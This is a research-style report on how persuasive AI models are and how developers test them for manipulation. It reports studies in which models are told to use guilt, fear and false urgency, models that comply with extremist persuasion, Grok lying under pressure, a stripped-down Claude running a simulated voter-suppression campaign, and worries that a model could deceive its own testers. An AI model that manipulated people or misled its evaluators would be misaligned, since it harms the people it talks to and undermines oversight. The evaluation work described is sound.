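Researchers have tested the first premise in large experiments and the second in a few. The other three depend much more on assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those three.

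### How far AI can shift beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade adults in the UK on 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

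The researchers also looked at what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for companies' finished models |
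| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 points |

Training affects a model's persuasiveness more than size does. By picking the best reply, the researchers raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so a rule that covers only the largest models would miss some persuasive ones.

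Personalisation had little effect, although people often worry about it and the EU code's entry on manipulation mentions it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The researchers estimated that all the techniques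 combined would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. A campaign could therefore mislead many people without intending to lie.

Views about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The model raised support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people probably had firm opinions. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

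In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two studies, Lisa Argyle calls AI effectively, "although not extraordinarily", persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the best human persuaders available, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

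| Persuader | Shift in political attitudes |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

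*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to a campaign video. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured the share who supported a policy immediately afterwards. On university fees for illegal immigrants, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. Part of this gap may be due to time, because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns.

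Claude models were the most persuasive in that study and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to use facts cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20 points to 11, although the same approach had worked best in the Science study. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another, and developers have released stronger models since these experiments.

### Whether changed beliefs lead to action

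*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. After a conversation of about seven minutes with a model that argued for the petition, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

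This shows that AI can change behaviour, but the change did not follow from changed beliefs as the severity argument assumes it would. The versions of the chatbot that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between changes in attitude and changes in behaviour.

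Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. This suggests that an election campaign might gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by using it to convert opponents. An experiment that measured only beliefs would not detect the increase in turnout.

The actions in these studies also took little money or effort. In the canvasser study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation, more than three times the increase that professional fundraisers achieved. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect from the earlier conversation. None of these experiments measured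 voting, which takes more effort than clicking through a petition and usually happens weeks or months after most of the campaigning.

### Real campaigns and voters' attention

The 2026 US midterms were a large test of AI in political advertising. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 elections (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). After the vote, Javaid reported for NPR that the advertisements had not swayed voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

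That result is reassuring about fake videos, though Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. It is weak evidence about chatbots, which can answer a voter's objections as a video can't. In the Science study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms, says that fundamental questions remain about how effective AI is.

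The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came to a similar judgement in February. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, it found that AI content measurably changes people's beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence that it manipulates people at scale. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* adds that the report found limited evidence that internet users share such content widely. Some covert influence may have gone undetected, but if AI had made millions of people switch sides, opinion polls would probably show it.

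Attention probably explains much of the gap between the experiments and real life. Participants in the debater study earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. A voter who gets a political message from a stranger can delete it. Rand says that chatbots persuade only if people engage with them, which AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) calls "a high bar to clear". But participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. That may have made them more guarded than people who talk to a covert bot, so in this respect the experiments may understate the risk.

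The attention problem is much smaller for a chatbot that voters already use. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. The company that runs the chatbot, or anyone who manages to tamper with it, can reach these people without having to persuade them to start a conversation, as a foreign agency must.

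### How well defences work

The most obvious defence against AI persuasion is an opposing campaign. If both candidates in an election use equally persuasive models, much of the effect could cancel out, as it does with advertising. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the companies supplying the models, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. Opposing campaigns also don't help against covert operations or scams, where only one side knows there is a contest.

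People's own scepticism protects them less than one might expect. In the debater study, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Research also hasn't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Suspicion of bias may protect people better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. But such suspicion also makes people less willing to accept accurate corrections.

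AI offers some protection against manipulation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, in which popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. However, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

The best-documented protection is that people drift back towards their old views. A campaign can respond by persuading them again just before the vote, or by talking to them many times. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

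### How many votes could change

A rough calculation shows which of these uncertainties matter most. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state election and a chatbot argues for one of two candidates. The number of votes it changes is:

voters × share reached × share who engage × share of those who switch × share of the effect left on polling day

The starting values are as follows:

- Reach is 20%, the share of US voters who planned to use AI to look into a race.
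- Attention is 5%, meaning that one in 20 of these people has a conversation as long and serious as those in the experiments. This is a guess.
- The effect is 2.5 switched votes per 100 conversations, based on the 2 to 3 points in the US presidential experiment. This is probably generous, since someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for the other one.
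- One third of the effect is left, as it was after a month in that experiment.

Under these assumptions, the chatbot reaches 1 million people, has 50,000 serious conversations, and changes 1,250 minds, of which about 420 stay changed until polling day. The table varies one assumption at a time, with results rounded to the nearest ten.

| Assumption | Low value | Votes changed | High value | Votes changed |
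|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4% | 80 | 100% | 2,080 |
| Attention | 0.5% | 40 | 50% | 4,170 |
| Effect | 1 in 100, at most what advertising achieves | 170 | 10 in 100, as for the Massachusetts ballot measure | 1,670 |
| Effect left | 14%, as after 5 to 10 months in the debater study | 180 | 100%, if people vote straight away | 1,250 |

If the chatbot's candidate would otherwise lose by 30,000 votes, about 15,000 people have to switch for the candidate to win, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. No single change in the table is enough. Two together can be enough, but only if one of them is high attention. High attention and full reach switch about 20,800 votes, and high attention and a large effect switch about 16,700. The chatbot switches 250,000 votes if all four values are high and about one if all four are low.

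The experiments estimate the size of the effect and how fast it fades, but they provide hardly any information about attention, which makes the biggest difference. A persuasion score alone therefore predicts little about the risk to an election. The calculation also leaves out the rival's chatbot, which would lower the total, and any effect on turnout, which could raise it.

### Comparison with a pathogen and a grid attack

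Even a stolen election is a different kind of harm from an epidemic or a long power cut:

| | Pathogen release | Attack on a power grid | Manipulation before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months, and it spreads by itself | Minutes to hours | Usually weeks or more, and each effect fades |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Engineers can restore power, but people may die first | People can change their minds back, but the winner may govern for years |
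| Attribution | The illness is obvious, but its origin may be unclear | The power cut is obvious, but the attacker may be unknown | It may be unclear whether anything happened |
| Victims | Potentially millions | Everyone who depends on the grid | Potentially millions, most of them affected slightly |

Speed is the strongest reason to classify manipulation separately from cyber and biological attacks. A contagious pathogen multiplies, so a small release can grow into a disaster before anybody responds. In experiments, the effects of AI persuasion shrink over time. People may pass on a false belief to their friends, but the experiments did not measure this because they followed only the people who had talked to the model.

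It is less clear whether the harm from manipulation can be reversed. Most individual changes of mind wear off, but a government elected by a few thousand manipulated votes could start a war or dismantle the courts. That harm would be as severe as anything on the EU code's list, but it depends on a close election and on what the winner does, whereas a pathogen doesn't need an institution to amplify its effects. Most successful manipulation will therefore not be catastrophic, although some could be.

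Supporters of the EU code can fairly reply that AI's contribution to the other risks is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But it stresses that an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and that studies of how much AI helps novices have had mixed results. For cyberattacks, it says people can rarely attribute a trend confidently to AI from incident reports.

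But releasing a dangerous pathogen is clearly a severe harm, whereas a two-point shift in a million people's opinions may lead to no further harm. On current evidence, the fifth premise holds for some possible outcomes of manipulation, but not for the effects researchers have measured.

### Models far more persuasive than today's

The argument that AI manipulation can cause harm on the scale of cyber and biological attacks is stronger if future models are much more persuasive than those in the experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz worries about such a model, which could talk people out of responding to it. Experiments with volunteers can't rule this out, because researchers can test only existing models.

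Existing results give some reasons to doubt that persuasion will improve without limit. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues projected that a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise persuasion by only 3.2 points, though better training could add more. They also note that influential theories of communication suggest hard psychological limits on persuasion. Human skill makes a fairly small difference too, as elite debaters beat random members of the public by less than 4 points.

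AI's advantage may also be limited, because in these tests it came mostly from making more claims, and readers can take in only so many. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A future model might, however, find better arguments instead of more of them.

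However, nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations between strangers, lasting minutes. It doesn't show what a model could do if it had advised someone every day for two years, had learned their fears, and had been right about most things. Rhetorical skill might matter less in that relationship than trust, which these experiments were too short to build. The small average gains from personalisation don't show this either, because a model in the Science study had only a participant's opinions and a few personal details to work with.

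A very persuasive model might not need a large audience to cause large-scale harm. The difficulty of reaching voters and holding their attention limits a model's effect on an election, but it would hardly protect a minister who relies on a model for briefings or the people who audit the model, since their job is to read what it writes.

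## Whether manipulation can be measured before a model is released

Developers can measure some aspects of manipulation before release. They can count how often a model uses manipulative tactics and run experiments to see whether talking to it changes what people believe or do. Nobody has yet shown how to use those results to estimate the probability of large-scale harm, which capability thresholds are supposed to track. Tests for cyber and biological risks have the same gap, though it is much narrower for cyber.

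### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a game between two models. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword and, without using it, tries to get a second model to say it. The first model loses if the second guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. xAI used this game as its only manipulation test for Grok 4.20, with a small model, Grok 3 Mini, as the opponent. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

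That conclusion depends on the game being easier than manipulating a person. It may be, since xAI calls the test particularly simple. But the opponent has no savings or loneliness to exploit, so a model could be bad at word games and still be good at romance scams. The score also fell even though Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on most of xAI's biology and hacking tests. One possible reason is that the newer model is less prone to deceive. In a separate test, it lied 27% of the time under pressure, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

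Developers can also ask people to rate a model's arguments. OpenAI did this for its o1 model in 2024, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Raters found o1's replies more persuasive than a typical human reply roughly 80 to 90% of the time, and OpenAI graded the model "medium" on the persuasion scale it later dropped. Ratings are quick to collect, but people can give a high rating to an argument that doesn't change their minds, or to a convincing lie.

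Another approach tests whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion when asked, regardless of whether the attempt would succeed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without the testers having to trick it.

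Google's results for the same model look quite different. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and few of the responses were overtly harmful. Both results could be right, because a calm, well-written case for joining an extremist group is an attempt at persuasion, but software that checks for overtly harmful text might miss it. A developer's result therefore depends heavily on what its testers ask for and what they count.

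Tests of flattery also measure what a model tends to do. xAI takes a question from a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, and writes two versions in which the user holds opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, about the same rate as Grok 4's. xAI files this test under loss of control, so someone who read only the manipulation section of its report would miss it.

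Only a randomised trial can show that a model changed anybody's mind. Researchers record what people believe, randomly assign some of them to talk to the model and the rest to a comparison group, and then ask everyone again. They may also offer everyone a chance to act on their views. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond random variation should come from the model.

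### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine trials of Gemini 3 Pro for Google DeepMind, the most thorough attempt so far to test a model specifically for manipulation. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran one trial on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then put about a third of them in each of three groups:

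- The baseline group had no contact with AI. They read flip cards that favoured one side.
- The "non-explicit steering" group exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- The "explicit steering" group talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

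Everyone then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one free and one that cost money. In the policy trials, people discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. They could sign a petition and give part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance trials, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health trials, they compared two food supplements and could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

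The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the paper's figures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

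| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
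| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and worked unusually well, which made the model look worse by comparison. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it less engaging. The weaker health result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

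Telling the model to manipulate people made little difference. The two AI groups differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes. On policy and finance, a model told not to deceive anyone changed nearly as many minds as one told to use manipulative tactics.

The results from Akbulut and colleagues are hard to treat as a measure of manipulation because they also count people whom the model convinced honestly, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy." The trials had no comparison group that talked to an AI without a hidden goal, so they can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of discussing a subject with a well-informed chatbot. In the finance trials, for example, people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them.

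### How often the model used manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity separately, and only in the policy trials. They used another language model to look for eight tactics in Gemini's replies, including appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on some other group were the most common.

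The researchers also had Gemini talk to simulated participants. The rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when Gemini's only task was to help the simulated person decide. Simulations are cheap to run, and the conditions ranked in the same order as in the human trials, but the rates were more than twice as high. A threshold for simulated conversations would therefore need to be different from one for real conversations.

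Counting tactics is partly subjective. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between experts and the judging model was 0.15, and agreement between experts and ordinary raters was about zero.

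The model didn't succeed more often when it used more tactics. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly correlated with what people did. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But a developer that trained its model to stop appealing to fear could improve its propensity score without making the model less persuasive.

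The paper also warns against generalising from one country to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more likely to sign petitions and donate, even though fewer of them strengthened their views on policy. However, the comparisons combined all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not whether AI had a larger or smaller effect on them.

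### What developers have reported

Google began using these methods on its own models before it published the studies. When it added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, it told Axios that it had developed new evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Two months later it reported the first results for Gemini 3 Pro, from a trial with 610 people in the UK.

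Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not do significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reports that the results were not near the alert threshold and that the model did not reach the critical level. It doesn't say what the threshold was, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model scored.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not its instructions encouraged them. This had little effect on the threshold decision. Google's manipulation level concerns misuse, so the company relies mainly on whether the model succeeds in changing minds. It saw no evidence that the extra tactics helped, but said it would keep monitoring the trend and look into further safeguards. For someone worried about ordinary users, who never asked for a manipulative chatbot, the increase is arguably the more important result.

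In Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, the comparison with the manipulation level alone takes up about 11 pages. Google also reports tests of how strong its misuse safeguards are for cyber and CBRN, but not for manipulation. Its framework requires such tests once a model reaches the manipulation level, so Argon presumably didn't reach it.

xAI's evidence is much thinner. A company that runs one word game and a company that recruits hundreds of volunteers can both report that they assessed harmful manipulation, and a reader who saw only their conclusions would have no idea how different the assessments were.

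### Why a significant effect doesn't mean a dangerous model

A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but the effect may still be small. With enough participants, a trial can detect a change too small to matter. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was more persuasive than a set of cards by a statistically significant margin, but according to Google it was still far from triggering an alert.

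In the finance trials, 62% of people whose model had instructions to manipulate staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. But British participants believed they could lose at most 50 pence, and people may be much more careful with their pensions. Google's threshold requires substantial changes in high-stakes contexts that lead to severe harm, so showing that a model meets it would take much more evidence.

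Average results also don't show which people changed. Suppose a model persuades 2% of people to hand over everything they own and has no effect on the rest. A trial that measured only the average change in opinion might miss this effect, which would be a disaster if millions of people used the model. Trials that recruit crowd workers who are used to experiments may also include few of that 2%.

A result that isn't statistically significant can also mislead, because a trial can miss a real effect. In the policy trials, donations rose from 12% to 15%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance even with about 1,200 people in each group. If real, that increase would give a campaign about a quarter more donors. The Gemini 3 Pro trial had only 200 to 400 people in each group, so the margin of error on a difference is roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably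 more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the trial detecting it.

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer would have to decide in advance what size of effect matters and then recruit enough people to rule it out. It would also need a reason, beyond the statistics, to think that an effect of that size in a low-stakes trial corresponds to serious harm outside the trial.

### Comparison with cyber and biological tests

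Cyber tests have the clearest scoring. Google gives its models hacking challenges, which they pass if they capture a "flag", a piece of hidden data. Many biology tests also have correct answers. A manipulation trial can record precisely that someone moved from 40 to 75 on a scale, but it has no answer key for determining whether the model manipulated them or gave them good reasons.

Missing or weak baselines are a smaller problem. xAI's report gives human scores for its biology tests, such as 22% on a virology test where Grok 4.20 got 54%, but none for MakeMeSay. Google compares its biological results with what people can find on the internet, and uses the flip cards as the baseline in its manipulation trials. The cards are a reasonable stand-in for a leaflet or a web page but a poor one for a skilled telephone fraudster, who is the right comparison for a model that runs scams. Researchers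 can fix this by hiring human persuaders, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with debaters and canvassers, though ethics approval would be harder to get for hiring professional fraudsters.

Cyber tests are much cheaper and faster than human trials of manipulation, mainly because a computer can be reset. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if a single attempt worked. This scoring reflects the real risk, because a hacker can also keep trying. Volunteers remember the arguments they have already heard, so each new prompt needs new people. Human trials will therefore tend to underestimate what a determined manipulator could do after testing thousands of approaches.

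Biology is a fairer comparison. Its nearest equivalent to a manipulation trial is a laboratory uplift trial. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had only preliminary results from one such trial, which had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the manipulation trial tested versions of Gemini 3 Pro itself. If the slowness and expense of human experiments justified dropping a risk category, they would also justify dropping biological risk.

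Ethical limits are tighter for manipulation trials than for hacking tests or laboratory trials, because the volunteers are the targets. A hacking test targets a computer, and volunteers in a laboratory trial help to carry out a task. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums and harmless choices, and tested the most aggressive version of the model only on simulated people. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

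No field has worked out how well test results carry over to real use. Google describes biological tests as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", because laboratory work depends on practical skills that a written test can't measure. Cyber tests come closest to reality, because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one. When Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and crossed the alert threshold, Google tried it on 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it solved none.

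A manipulation test can't similarly be made harder and more realistic at the same time, because realism would require long relationships and serious consequences. King describes Google's published materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but warns in the same post that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Akbulut and colleagues studied only text conversations in which the model itself did the persuading, so their results don't cover cloned voices, companion apps or people who use a model to write posts for an influence operation.

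Manipulation is much harder to test for than hacking, but not clearly harder than biological risks. A threshold based on trials would be crude, but a developer could still use it to detect that a new model was far more persuasive than the last one, which is the change that would matter most.

### Is monitoring the better instrument?

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. The argument is fairly good for influence operations. OpenAI has caught uses such as writing articles for a fake institute and drafting progress reports for Russian operatives, which Google's trials don't cover. Monitoring also picks up tactics that no tester thought of, and it can follow a user for a year.

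But monitoring has no control group. OpenAI can see that an account produced 500 posts, or that a user's opinions changed over six months of conversation. It can't see what would have happened without the model. Researchers can measure the model's effect directly in a trial, though only with small stakes and short conversations.

Tests are also better than monitoring at catching problems that come from the model's own training. The increase in manipulative tactics between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro appeared in tests during development, when Google could still have changed the model. With monitoring alone, the company would have had to notice the increase in customers' conversations with the model. Kowal and colleagues found models willing to argue for extremism, another defect that a developer could detect before release, without human volunteers.

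A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of a model, so it has to rely on testing for those. On its own servers, it could combine testing and monitoring by releasing a new model to a random selection of users first and comparing them with people who still had the old one. This would provide a control group under realistic conditions, and it could run for months. It would be particularly useful for studying flattery and dependence, because the developer could check whether users of the new model spent longer in conversation or showed more signs of distress. The developer would be experimenting on customers, so it would need their informed consent and a rule for stopping early if the new model was doing harm.

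## Whether legal duties have changed what developers do

Developers have published much more about manipulation since August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI and xAI tie their new sections on manipulation to the EU code, so the law has clearly changed what some companies write. It is less clear whether the law has changed what they test. The best evidence that it did is a simulated influence campaign that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 and made more difficult in July, but the company also had other reasons to build it.

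### Frameworks before and after August 2025

Four developers that signed the code's safety chapter have since changed how their published frameworks treat manipulation:

| Developer | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not covered | Capability threshold since September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Not covered | Covered in a second framework, but not in the main one |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion in April 2025 | Covered in a second framework since May 2026, without tiers |
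| xAI | Not named as a risk | Named since June 2026, without a specific approach |

Other signatories had changed less by the end of 2025, at least in public. When METR compared twelve frameworks that December, Amazon's and Microsoft's did not list manipulation, and METR's index showed that Mistral AI had not published a framework. Among companies that had not signed the code, NVIDIA listed manipulation, but Meta, which had refused to sign, did not. At that point, whether a company had signed was a poor guide to whether its public framework listed manipulation.

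Amazon and Microsoft may still be complying with the code, since either could have a manipulation tier that only the AI Office has seen. Microsoft, which had objected to the category, also has little reason to publicize its work on manipulation.

The law may not explain all of the new text on manipulation in developers' safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025, along with sections on misalignment and on models that copy and adapt themselves. Companies may have added some of the manipulation text because they were broadening their frameworks as models improved.

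### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic's main framework is voluntary. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new and far deadlier ones, opportunities for AI systems to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in fields such as AI. Manipulation of the public isn't one of them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated two weeks later, describes the thresholds as covering the same subjects.

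Anthropic reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not want to expand the policy to include every legal obligation, so it covers additional requirements in separate documents. Other concerns fall under its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

Anthropic's policy does address manipulation by the model itself. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers look for evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. At the threshold for automated research, it warns that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to tamper with the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly worries that a very persuasive model could convince its testers that it is harmless.

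Anthropic covers manipulation of the public in its second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the framework listed its risks as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The Anthropic hub describes the framework in almost the same sentence but adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added manipulation to the framework later, or it may have left it out of the announcement because that was mainly about California's SB 53, which doesn't require developers to cover it. Either way, manipulation seems to be in the framework mostly because of European rules.

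According to the hub, the compliance framework has a "tiered system" for evaluating models against the risks it covers. That goes further than OpenAI's public document, which has no tiers for manipulation.

It matters which framework covers a risk. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, shares it with its board and submits it to outside reviewers. In its report on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, Anthropic (2026) writes that external evaluators also test versions of its models under the compliance framework, and that their findings contribute to its decisions about systemic risks and launches.

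Like manipulation, cyber offence has no threshold in the voluntary policy but is included in the compliance framework. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 16 pages on cyber and fewer than two on influence campaigns, plus two on elections. Being left out of the voluntary policy therefore doesn't explain why manipulation gets so much less attention.

### Anthropic's simulated influence campaign

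Anthropic first reported the test in April 2026, for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, describes a test in which the model gets tools for posting on simulated social networks and has to run a covert campaign while moderators and opponents obstruct it. The aim in one scenario is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to find and inflame divisions between groups of people. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training because the finished model refuses.

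Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the 70 criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1% in the other scenario, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction, and outside evaluators agreed. It was poor at managing networks of fake personas and coordinating their posts.

According to the summary, the test is about influence "through persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting at scale". The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation lists the same three means in the same order. If the summary's wording comes from Anthropic, the company probably designed the test with the code in mind.

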